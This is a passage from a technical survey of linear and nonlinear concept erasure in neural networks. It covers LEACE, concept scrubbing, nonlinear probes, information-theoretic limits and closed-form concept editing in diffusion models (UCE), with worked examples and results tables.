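| B | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

INLP's probe finds the difference between the two coordinates, which is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. After INLP deletes this difference, a threshold of 1 on either coordinate still classifies three of the four texts correctly. A second round would delete the only direction left and reduce every text to (0, 0).

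The perpendicular projection erases the concept by setting the first coordinate to zero, which produces an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear estimate from the second coordinate, which carries no information about the class. This halves the average squared change, and a later unit that takes the first coordinate as input still receives the part unrelated to the class.

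*Oracle LEACE*, a follow-up by the same research group at EleutherAI, describes an even smaller change for an editor who knows the true class of every vector. The paper warns that this change can make the concept easier for nonlinear predictors to find, because the change depends on the class.

### From a projection to a weight edit

LEACE changes representations, but a linear layer that reads them can absorb the change. If the next step computes Wx + c, then

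W(Px + b) + c = (WP)x + (Wb + c)

so replacing W with WP and adding Wb to the constant has exactly the same effect as erasing the concept from x first. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same trick with INLP to obtain a "debiased" weight matrix. For two classes, the LEACE version is

WP = W − Wd(Σ⁻¹d)ᵀ / ((Σ⁻¹d)ᵀd)

This is ROME's update with d as the key, zero as the new value, and the covariance matrix Σ in place of C. ROME edits the value for one subject, whereas LEACE makes the matrix map the difference between two class means to zero.

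LEACE can be folded into a model's weights only if a linear step directly follows the erased vector. The keys of a feed-forward block meet this condition because they are multiplied directly by W_out. Hidden states don't, because each layer normalises them before applying its matrices, and the unnormalised version also passes to later layers. Erasing a concept from hidden states generally requires running LEACE as an extra step inside the model.

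Some debiasing methods edit the feed-forward weights directly. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) treats stereotypical prompts as keys, searches for values that favour "he", "she" or "they", and uses projections to weaken the link between these keys and values. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) combines this method with LEACE and reports comparable or better results.

### What "no linear predictor" leaves out

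The proof covers convex losses, which don't include accuracy. Suppose a feature equals 1 for nine in ten examples of class A and −9 for the rest, while for class B it equals −1 for nine in ten and 9 for the rest. Both classes have mean zero, so a fully trained logistic regression outputs a constant. Yet a threshold at zero, which standard training won't find, classifies 90% of the examples correctly. The proof also doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, which can recover much more.

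The equality of means also holds only for the data used to compute them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to four vision models' representations of face images, for 85 pairs of attributes. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theorem requires. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554. The difference comes from estimation error, which shrinks as the fitting sample grows relative to the number of dimensions.

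A larger shift in the data weakens the erasure more. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) used LEACE to remove language identity from three language models. Classifiers tested on other datasets still recognised the languages used for fitting with roughly 50–80% accuracy, and languages absent from the fitting data with almost 100% accuracy.

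### Gender and profession in BERT

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP on BERT. To remove part-of-speech information, INLP deleted 360 dimensions and LEACE deleted only 17, so LEACE left far more of the representation intact.

The LEACE paper also tested a profession classifier on BERT's representations of biographies, before and after removing gender from them. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. To measure fairness, the paper took the difference between the classifier's true-positive rates for men and women in each profession, then combined these differences as a root mean square. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised it again to 0.158.

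LEACE gave men and women the same average representation across all the biographies, but the gap compares them within each profession, where the averages can still differ. Ravfogel and colleagues had already pointed out that a linear predictor can still tell male nurses from female ones even when the dataset as a whole is guarded for gender. A refitted classifier can use such differences.

For this reason, they trained each INLP probe on the members of one randomly chosen profession. Their procedure, which includes refitting, reduced the gap on BERT from 0.184 to 0.095. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, but INLP's extra deletions may have provided some protection that LEACE isn't designed to provide.

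### When the concept is correlated with the task

He and colleagues prove that the conflict between protecting a whole dataset and protecting its subgroups is unavoidable if the concept and the task are correlated. In their main example, a hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays that others can use to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing who has had a chest tube. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others.

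A perfect linear score for pneumothorax, 1 if it is present and 0 otherwise, averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one. LEACE forces these averages to be equal, so any linear score that still detects the disease must offset the gap, for instance by scoring images with a tube 0.77 lower. Two patients with the same diagnosis then get different scores depending on whether they have had a tube. With binary labels, no representation can be linearly guarded both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the disease.

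After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear pneumothorax detector dropped from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a linear predictor could still identify those with a tube, though its AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.606. Part of the remaining signal came from applying the map to new data. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the images to be released, the AUROC was still 0.530 in one diagnosis group and 0.564 in the other.

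Their alternative, TC-LEACE, uses the same formula but equalises the means within each diagnosis, which requires removing at most two directions. It does not hide what the diagnosis reveals about tubes. Disease detection recovered to 0.865. On new patients, linear leakage within diagnoses was 0.624, slightly higher than with LEACE, probably because so few images show a tube without a pneumothorax. When the map was fitted on the released images, this leakage was close to 0.5 in both groups.

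Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, protect the task in a different way. Their method, SPLINCE, adds a second condition to LEACE. If Σ_XY holds the covariances between the representation and the task label, P must satisfy

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE picks the one that changes the representation least. A solution exists if the two sets of covariance directions share no direction after whitening.

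SPLINCE deletes the same directions as LEACE and differs only in where it maps the vectors. Holstege and colleagues prove that this makes no difference to a linear classifier refitted without regularisation, because an invertible linear map connects the two versions of the data. On the X-rays, He and colleagues confirmed this result, finding that the scores of retrained linear predictors differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods. SPLINCE can help when the later weights stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model, or when the classifier is refitted with regularisation.

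Holstege and colleagues applied erasure at the last layer of frozen Llama models and tested them on sentences about professions. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, but keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one. A factor of 1 means no effect.

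| | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE, but the effect was larger than the original in both Llama 2 models and smaller in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance therefore doesn't preserve the model's behaviour, even at the last layer. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where more nonlinear steps follow.

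One can also separate the concept from the task before erasing it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, trained a transformation to do this and then applied existing erasure methods. Accuracy in the worst-served group rose by 21.89 points on average, with similar leakage. Training the transformation requires iterative optimisation, so the procedure is no longer closed-form.

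### Concept scrubbing: erasing at every layer

Equal means at one layer don't guarantee equal means at the next. In the ReLU example from the first section, two classes with the same mean became linearly separable after one nonlinear step. A single erasure is therefore not enough to stop a whole model from using a concept linearly.

Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They run labelled texts through the first layer, fit LEACE to the resulting hidden states and erase the concept from them. They then pass the erased states through the second layer, fit and apply a new map to its output, and repeat this up to the last layer. The order matters because each erasure changes the input to all later layers. If they had fitted all the maps on the original model, the second map would equalise class means that no longer occur once the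 first map is in place. Fitting the maps in order leaves the concept linearly guarded at every layer, at least on the fitting texts.

The LEACE paper used scrubbing to test whether language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. It measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions, where a lower number means better predictions.

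| LLaMA 7B | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.69 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 |
| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 |

Scrubbing made the model two and a half times worse at prediction, whereas erasing random directions did no measurable harm. The damage must therefore come from the specific directions LEACE deleted. It can't come from removing hundreds of extra dimensions, as INLP does, because LEACE removes so few.

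It is harder to say that LLaMA uses the concept "part of speech". LEACE avoids the faulty probes that Kumar and colleagues criticised, but the class means it equalises also reflect anything correlated with the concept. Nouns and verbs also differ in meaning, position and typical neighbours, and next-word prediction could depend on any of these differences. Erasing random directions is a weak control because most of them probably have little effect on the model's predictions. A better control would erase another labelling of words that is equally easy to read from the hidden states but has no grammatical meaning.

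The scrubbed model may also fail because its hidden states are unlike those that occurred in training. Belrose and colleagues found that hidden states can become extremely long during scrubbing. An oblique projection can lengthen a vector, as it did in the four-text example, where (0, 1) became (1, 1), and scrubbing applies such a projection at every layer. Some of the lost accuracy could come from these unfamiliar hidden states rather than from missing grammatical information.

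The experiment shows that LLaMA depends heavily on directions linearly related to parts of speech. Belrose and colleagues want scrubbing tested on much narrower concepts, with checks that the model's behaviour changes as expected.

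## Recovering a linearly erased concept with a nonlinear predictor

LEACE gives every class of a concept the same mean, but the classes can still differ in every other way. Take four equally common texts with the representations (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and let the concept be whether the two signs agree. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded from the start. There is no covariance for LEACE to remove, and it leaves all four points where they are. Yet two ReLU units are enough to recover the concept, because

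ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't. If the next feed-forward block contains these two units, the concept is back in linear form one step after the erasure.

The two classes differ in their covariance, since x₁ and x₂ move together in one class and in opposite directions in the other. Classes in a real network can differ in many such ways. A BERT representation has 768 entries, so LEACE equalises 768 means, but it equalises none of the 295,296 distinct entries in the covariance matrix.

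### Leaks through a classifier's own labels

Even when a classifier is linear, another predictor can recover the erased concept from its labels. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied classifiers trained for a different task, such as predicting professions from representations without linear gender information. Earlier work had assumed that the predicted professions would also contain no gender information.

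The classifiers are log-linear models, that is, logistic regression and its multiclass version. They compute one linear score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Ravfogel and colleagues measure leakage by V-information, which is how much the best predictor in a chosen family V lowers log loss relative to the best constant prediction. If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information.

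"Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications" proves that the labels predicted by a two-label classifier can't leak more about the erased concept than the representation does. The proof covers a simplified logistic regression that outputs only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on which side of a boundary the input lies. A second model of this kind that takes the first model's label as input can only copy, reverse or ignore that label. A single model applied directly to the representation could produce the same output, so the second model recovers nothing more about the concept.

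The four points show why the simplification matters. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 separates (1, 1) from the other three. If a classifier uses this line, every text it labels 1 has signs that agree, and two thirds of the texts it labels 0 have signs that disagree. The label therefore carries 0.31 of a possible 1 bit about the concept, although logistic regression on the points themselves learns nothing about it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the points aren't guarded against the simplified models. The same line classifies three of the four correctly.

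Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version for accuracy. Suppose the two classes of the concept are equally common and no linear classifier beats guessing by more than ε. Then, for any linear classifier with two labels, the label frequencies differ between the classes by at most 4ε, summed over both labels. In the four-point example, ε is 0.25 and the difference is 1, which equals the bound. But LEACE's theorem covers convex losses and not accuracy, so it doesn't ensure that ε is small.

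With more than two labels, the protection fails completely. Give a classifier these four scores, one for each quadrant of the plane:

x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂

For the point (1, 1), the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the largest score identifies the quadrant. The coordinates' signs agree in the first and third quadrants, so a second linear classifier can predict the concept from the quadrant label without error. The scores themselves are still guarded, since each averages zero in both classes, so recovering the concept depends on the nonlinear step of picking the largest score.

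The construction works for any set of flat boundaries through the origin, provided that each region between them contains only one class. Let θ₁, θ₂, … be vectors perpendicular to the boundaries. The score for a region is the sum of the products θₖᵀx, each multiplied by the sign it has inside that region. At a point in the region, every term is therefore positive. The score for any other region has at least one of these signs reversed, so it is lower at that point.

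This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which states that no computation on a representation can increase its mutual information with the concept. The four points carry one full bit about the concept, so the inequality allows the labels to carry one bit as well. Guardedness means only that linear predictors can't use that bit. A nonlinear step can put it into a form that they can use, increasing V-information without increasing mutual information.

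A language model's output layer is also a log-linear classifier that scores every token in the vocabulary. Even if an edit linearly erases a concept from the last hidden state, the model's choice of words can still depend on it. The *LEACE* paper acknowledges in a footnote that softmax outputs can leak the concept to another classifier, but notes that this setup isn't linear.

### Adversarial and ordinary classifiers on biographies

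Ravfogel and colleagues tested how much of an erased concept can be recovered from real representations. They used RLACE to remove gender from BERT's last-layer representations of short biographies. RLACE trains a linear predictor to recover the concept while training a projection to prevent this. Afterwards, the accuracy of linear classifiers was no more than 2% above that of always guessing the most common gender.

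They then trained two log-linear models together. The first assigned each biography one of 2 to 64 labels with no fixed meaning, and the second predicted gender from the label. With only 4 to 8 labels, the pair recovered almost all the information about gender. BERT's representations therefore have enough nonlinear structure for something like the quadrant construction to work in practice.

But this first model was trained to leak, unlike a profession classifier. In a test on 15 random pairs of professions, classifiers trained only to tell the two professions apart leaked much less than models trained to reveal gender. For more than two labels, the published results cover only the adversarial pair, so they don't show how much an ordinary classifier for all 28 professions in the dataset would leak.

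### Nonlinear probes after LEACE

A direct test is to train a small neural network to predict the concept from the erased representation. Saillenfest and Lemberger (*Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, 2025) did this for LEACE and their own method, LEOPARD. They erased gender from GloVe word vectors and from BERT's representations of biographies, and race from representations of tweets, where "race" means whether the tweet's language resembles African-American or Standard American English.

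| | Gender, word vectors | Gender, biographies | Race, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| Probe on original vectors | 100.0% | 99.4% | 88.0% |
| Probe after LEACE | 96.3% | 98.6% | 84.5% |
| Probe after LEOPARD | 51.8% | 55.9% | 57.2% |
| Dimensions kept by LEACE | 298 of 300 | 767 of 768 | 299 of 300 |
| Dimensions kept by LEOPARD | 125 of 300 | 150 of 768 | 15 of 300 |

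LEACE made almost no difference to these probes, because it makes the smallest change that stops linear predictors and so leaves nearly everything else for nonlinear ones to use. It did make the concept somewhat harder to learn, measured by the number of bits needed to encode the labels using a probe. For the biographies, that number rose from 2,700 to 15,700, but stronger methods raised it to around 200,000.

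LEOPARD is also a linear projection, so a linear eraser can stop nonlinear probes. The projection is optimized to give the classes the same distribution, not just the same mean. LEOPARD compares distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the class means after a kernel maps the vectors to infinitely many nonlinear features. With a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The results above come from a version that applies a form of LEACE first, because LEOPARD alone struggled to remove strong linear signals.

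LEOPARD's drawback is the number of dimensions it deletes. A classifier predicted profession with 80.0% accuracy before erasure, 79.8% after LEACE and 65.5% after LEOPARD. An editor could fold LEOPARD's projection into a following weight matrix, as with LEACE, but the edit wouldn't be closed-form because gradient descent has to find the projection.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased three concepts from the middle layer of 13 newer language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters: gender in biographies, sycophancy (giving answers that suit the user's views) and whether a response is safe. Across the 39 combinations of model and concept, a nonlinear probe was still 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label after LEACE, and about 14 to 16 points more accurate after INLP, which deletes more dimensions.

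They also tried a second closed-form step, which computes the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices and deletes the two directions in which this difference is largest. These are the average accuracies over the 13 models.

| | Guessing | Probe after LEACE | Probe after LEACE and covariance step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
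| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

For sycophancy, nearly everything the probe detected after LEACE was a difference in covariance, as in the four-point example. Removing that difference in Mistral 7B lowered the probe's accuracy from 92.0% to 55.1%, which is chance level. Most of the leakage for gender and about half of it for safety remained, so those concepts evidently leave more complicated traces.

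In the four-point example, this step would delete the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which span the whole plane, so it would erase everything along with the concept. A representation with thousands of dimensions loses only two, and accuracy on the related task barely changed for most models.

The two sets of results differ for gender in biographies. After LEACE, a probe reached 98.6% in Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests but averaged 74.3% in those of Avitan and colleagues. The tests used different models, layers and probes. Saillenfest and Lemberger had about 260,000 biographies for training, whereas Avitan and colleagues trained a small network for at most 200 steps on 7,200.

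A weak probe can miss information that is present, as a result on Gemma 3 12B shows. The probe for gender scored 53.9% after LEACE, the same as always guessing the most common label. It scored 60.6% after the covariance step had deleted two more directions. Deleting directions can't add information about gender, so the first probe must have missed information that was still there. Although a successful probe proves that a concept is recoverable, a probe can fail on a recoverable concept because it is too small or its training stopped too early.

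### Erasers built for nonlinear predictors

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025) aim for full statistical independence between the representation and the concept in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. LEACE removes the covariance between the representation and the concept, while their method, Obliviator, tries to remove the covariance between all smooth functions of the representation and all functions of the concept. In the four-point example, x₁ and x₂ each have zero covariance with the concept, but their product x₁x₂ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other.

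The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) combines all these covariances into one number. For n texts, an estimate of it is

HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH)

where K contains the similarities between the representations of every pair of texts, L contains the similarities between their concept labels, and H subtracts the averages. With a suitable kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent.

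Obliviator repeats two steps. It first trains a small network to transform the representations so that their HSIC with the concept falls while their HSIC with the original representations, and with task labels if available, stays high. It then solves an eigenvalue problem to find the functions most closely related to the information worth keeping, among those that have no covariance with the concept. The outputs of these functions become the input to the next round. Earlier kernel methods applied a linear erasure once in the kernel's feature space, which stops only predictors that are linear in those same features. Obliviator has to protect against whatever nonlinear features an adversary computes from its output, and that problem has no closed-form solution.

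Akbari and colleagues removed gender from biographies and race from two sets of tweets, one labelled by sentiment and the other by whether the tweet mentions another user. They then trained several nonlinear probes on the result and used the accuracy of the best one. Obliviator reduced that accuracy to about chance in every case. The table gives the distance from chance, in percentage points, for the best of the five other methods they tested.

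| BERT representations | Tweets, mention | Tweets, sentiment | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for the task, task labels available | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Not fine-tuned, no task labels | 12 | 9 | 8 |

INLP was the only linear method among the five, which did not include LEACE. The other four (AdS, kSAL, FaRM and KRaM) were designed to remove nonlinear information. The figures therefore show that several earlier nonlinear methods were also incomplete, but they don't measure how much information linear erasure leaves behind.

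Fully erasing a concept usually reduced task performance, by an amount that depended on the model. When Obliviator had access to the profession labels, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model lost only a little profession accuracy once gender was erased, while BERT lost more. Akbari and colleagues infer that the conflict between erasing gender and preserving profession comes partly from how a model has learned to represent them, and not only from their correlation in the labour market.

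Avitan and colleagues retested Obliviator, allowing accuracy on a related concept, such as profession, to fall by at most five points. Under this limit, Obliviator reduced prediction of the erased concept to chance in 13 of 39 settings, but in none of the 13 for gender. Their own method, MANCE, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each representation to weaken the probe's prediction, but only along directions in which similar natural representations vary. With LEACE and the covariance step applied first, MANCE reduced prediction to chance in 34 of the 38 settings that stayed within the limit, including 12 of 13 for gender.

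Avitan and colleagues caution that these results are measurements with one type of probe, not guarantees. Neither method is a weight edit. MANCE moves each vector differently and has to look up that vector's nearest neighbours, so no single matrix can reproduce it. It took about eight minutes to fit and apply to one dataset, compared with four seconds for LEACE. Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from the original, in which case it can't go back into the model.

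### What perfect erasure would cost

*LEACE* proves an exact theorem about linear predictors. A corresponding guarantee for all predictors would require removing all information about the concept, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information can then be preserved.

Let X be the original representation, A the concept, and T the erased representation, which an eraser computes from X without knowing A. Write H for entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a variable, and I for mutual information. Perfect erasure means I(T; A) = 0. Since T depends on A only through X,

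I(T; X) = I(T; A) + I(T; X | A) = I(T; X | A) ≤ H(X | A)

An erased representation can therefore keep at most the information that X contains beyond the concept. The paper assumes that X has finitely many values and that each belongs to only one class, so H(X | A) = H(X) − H(A). A concept with two classes has an entropy of at most one bit, so perfectly erasing gender need not, in principle, remove more than one bit per text.

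The four points reach this limit. They carry two bits, one of which is the concept, and deleting x₂ while keeping x₁ preserves the other. Half of the texts whose signs agree have x₁ = 1, as do half of those whose signs differ, so no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can recover the concept from x₁. LEACE keeps both bits, so a nonlinear predictor can still recover the concept. The covariance step removes both bits because it deletes the whole plane.

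The paper shows that, in general, this is possible when the two classes have the same set of probabilities, even if they assign them to different points. An eraser can then pair points of equal probability across the classes and map each pair to one output. If the probabilities don't match, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information, and finding the best pairing is computationally hard, so the paper uses an approximation. In tests on artificial three-dimensional data, its method reached the limit when the probabilities matched. LEACE and INLP kept much of the information but leaked the concept, while FaRM and KRaM did the reverse.

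The bound can overstate how much useful information an eraser preserves, because mutual information doesn't measure whether the remaining information is usable. If all the points are equally likely, any pairing is optimal, including a random one that pairs a surgeon's biography with a poet's. The erased vectors would keep almost all the original information, but a network trained on the original vectors would probably produce nonsense from them. The method also requires the probability of every representation, which is difficult to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

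Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can efficiently edit a representation to stop every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without destroying the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. An eraser would then have to find and remove something that nobody can decode without the key, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The conjecture is compatible with the bound, which concerns what an ideal eraser could keep, not how to find one. Encryption is less worrying for a network than for privacy, because later layers can't use an encrypted concept either, unless their weights contain the key.

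### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A probe is a new predictor trained on labels for the concept, whereas the network's later layers already have their own weights and may compute something else. Suppose the only unit applied to the four points is ReLU(x₁). A probe on the points can recover the concept perfectly, but the unit's output is independent of the concept. If the later units are instead ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), the network does compute the concept. The probe scores the same in both cases because its score doesn't depend on the later units.

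If a representation contains no information about a concept, nothing computed from that representation alone can depend on it. But a network doesn't necessarily use all the information its representation contains. To show that it uses a concept, one has to change the concept inside the network and see whether the output changes.

Erasure and linear probing can point to different layers. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech from BERT, one layer at a time. Its masked-word prediction changed only mildly for layers up to the eighth and worsened most at the eleventh. Earlier work had found that linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. One explanation is that BERT doesn't use the concept until late. Another is that the layers after an early erasure rebuild it, either from nonlinear traces or from the words themselves, which still largely determine their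 part of speech.

Belrose and colleagues respond to the worry about nonlinear traces by arguing that erasing the linear part may be enough in practice, since research on the inner workings of networks has often found features encoded in linear subspaces. Their scrubbing experiment supports this to some extent. LLaMA's predictions became far worse when they linearly erased part-of-speech information at every layer, and the damage should have been smaller if the model could have relied on nonlinear traces. But this support is limited because the model's weights were fixed and its training had never required it to use such traces.

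They left open whether a network that trains with the erasure in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a case where it did. The experiment applied LEACE at layer 9 of the image model DINOv2 during training, to remove information about an image's background. At that layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could predict the background again.

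The mechanism was the same as in the four-point example. The classes had equal means at layer 9 but differently oriented covariances, and the next ReLU layer turned this difference in covariance back into a difference in means. The paper finds such a covariance code at every ReLU layer and reports that training strengthens it when the linear erasure is repeatedly refitted. So later layers can recover an erased concept without an outside probe, although this doesn't show how much the final output depends on the concept.

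Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment on tweets provides some evidence about outputs. They trained nonlinear sentiment classifiers on the erased representations and compared how often tweets from each racial group received each label. The dataset had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, balanced by race, so an unbiased classifier should show little difference. Summed over the two labels, the difference was 0.26 without erasure, 0.17 after LEACE, and between 0.04 and 0.06 after KRaM and FaRM. Although the classifiers weren't trained to predict race, their labels still differed by race after LEACE, which removed only about a third of the difference.

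Linear erasure works better when nothing nonlinear follows it. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied LEACE to document embeddings, vectors that search systems compare by similarity. Before erasure, documents from the same source or in the same language formed clusters. Afterwards the clusters overlapped and similarity search improved, most of all where the source or language was a dominant direction in the embeddings. Erasure never worsened the results for finding translation pairs. A nonlinear probe might still identify the language of these documents, but similarity search has no hidden units that could recover it.

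## Unified Concept Editing: closed-form erasure in image generators

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) applies MEMIT's least-squares update to image generators. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues introduced it in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) to stop a model from drawing a chosen object or imitating a chosen artist. To erase something, UCE copies the new values from another phrase, so it doesn't need the gradient search that ROME and MEMIT use to find them.

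### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of perhaps 20 steps. Before the first step, a text encoder turns the prompt into one embedding c per token, and every step uses these same embeddings. At each step, the cross-attention layers of the denoising network multiply each embedding by two matrices, giving W_k c and W_v c. The layers compare the vectors W_k c with vectors from the unfinished image to give each image region a set of weights over the tokens. Each region then receives a sum of the vectors W_v c, weighted by its token weights. The rest of the network, which is nonlinear, uses these sums to predict the noise to remove.

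In attention, W_k c is the "key" and W_v c is the "value". In editing, both are outputs of the matrices being changed, W_k and W_v. Their shared input, the embedding c, corresponds to the key k in language-model editing.

The embeddings come straight from the text encoder, so editing one cross-attention layer doesn't change the inputs to the edited matrices in another. MEMIT has to recompute its keys after each layer, but UCE doesn't. If an edit preserves the outputs for all of a prompt's embeddings in every edited matrix, the same starting noise must lead to the same picture. (Stable Diffusion usually also runs the network on an empty prompt, whose outputs would have to stay the same too.)

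### The UCE update

Let the columns of C₁ be the embeddings to erase and those of C* their replacements. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, for example, the replacement can be "art". The columns of C₀ are embeddings to keep. For W_k and W_v separately, UCE chooses the change D that minimises

‖(W + D)C₁ − WC*‖² + ‖DC₀‖²

With R = WC* − WC₁, this is MEMIT's objective with λ = 1, so the same derivation gives

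D = RC₁ᵀ(C₀C₀ᵀ + C₁C₁ᵀ)⁻¹

UCE differs from MEMIT only in its inputs. MEMIT samples its preserved keys from ordinary text, while the person using UCE lists the concepts to keep. The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole space, so Gandikota and colleagues add one artificial kept vector along each coordinate axis. This adds the identity matrix, usually multiplied by a weight, inside the brackets.

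The same formula can also suppress nudity, with the empty prompt as the replacement. To balance the genders in pictures of doctors, the editor adds multiples of "male" and "female" to the embedding of "doctor". Finding the right multiples takes repeated rounds of generating and classifying images, so this use is not purely closed-form.

### What least squares secures

UCE's formula gives the smallest possible total squared error over the listed embeddings, including the artificial ones. It doesn't guarantee zero error for any particular embedding or that the generator will produce any particular picture.

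In the 2×2 example, let W be the identity, (1, 0) the concept to erase, (0, 1) its replacement and (0.6, 0.8) a concept to keep. If the identity term in the update formula has weight 1, the output for the erased concept moves 45% of the way to its target, and the output for the kept concept moves by 0.23. With a weight of 0.01, the erased concept's output moves 98% of the way and the kept concept's output moves by 0.01. But the output for the replacement, which isn't among the concepts to keep, then moves by 1.03.

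Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to prove in *SPEED* that UCE's error on kept concepts can never be zero. Their proof has a gap, because it applies a bound for nonzero singular values to a matrix whose singular values can be zero. If every kept embedding is orthogonal to every erased one, UCE's error on the kept concepts is zero. Embeddings of real concepts overlap, so some error is likely in practice, and its size depends on how much they overlap.

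Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, describe this dependence. Let c be the only erased embedding, p a kept one, and N the matrix that UCE inverts. Then

‖Dp‖ / ‖Dc‖ = |cᵀN⁻¹p| / (cᵀN⁻¹c)

The right-hand side is ROME's leakage fraction with N in place of C, so the more a kept concept overlaps with the erased one, the more its output changes. Zhang and colleagues compare this to linear regression, where the best-fitting line may pass through none of the points.

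However, a line fitted to only two points passes through both, and least squares can likewise fit any set of linearly independent embeddings exactly. In the 2×2 example, the ratio is 0.37 when the identity matrix has weight 1 and approaches zero as that weight shrinks, although the ordinary overlap between the two embeddings stays at 0.6. So when the list is short, errors on the listed embeddings come mainly from the added identity matrix. When the list has more embeddings than the space has dimensions, some conflict is usually unavoidable.

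### Two projections

Zhang and colleagues replace the penalty on kept concepts with an exact constraint, as AlphaEdit does in language models.

The first projection chooses the replacement. The editor lists some safe concepts as the columns of a matrix S, and the method takes the point in their span closest to c:

c* = S(SᵀS)⁺Sᵀc

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. A closer replacement generally needs a smaller edit. The second projection confines the edit to the null space of the kept embeddings. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for that space and x = Uᵀc, the update is

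D = W(c* − c)xᵀUᵀ / ‖x‖²

In the 2×2 example, with (0, 1) as the replacement, this gives the same matrix as the projected update in the first section. That matrix protects (0.6, 0.8) but changes the output for the unlisted (0, 1).

As in AlphaEdit's theorem, the outputs for all kept embeddings and their weighted sums stay the same. The erased embedding also produces exactly its replacement's output if x isn't zero. But the update's size is ‖W(c* − c)‖ / ‖x‖, which becomes very large if c lies almost in the span of the kept concepts. AlphaEdit limits such updates with a size penalty, which this formula lacks.

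When the list of concepts to keep is long, the editor can protect just the top k singular directions of their embeddings. The output for a kept concept can then change by at most ‖D‖ times the largest singular value left out.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies W by a rotation, also computed in closed form, instead of adding a change to it. In a small test with pictures of cats, halving the weights made almost no difference, while rotating a whole layer's outputs changed what the model generated. A rotation preserves the lengths of all outputs and the angles between them, so it can't merge a concept with its replacement and leave the replacement in place. For example, any rotation that takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) must move (0, 1) somewhere else.

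### Results for objects and styles

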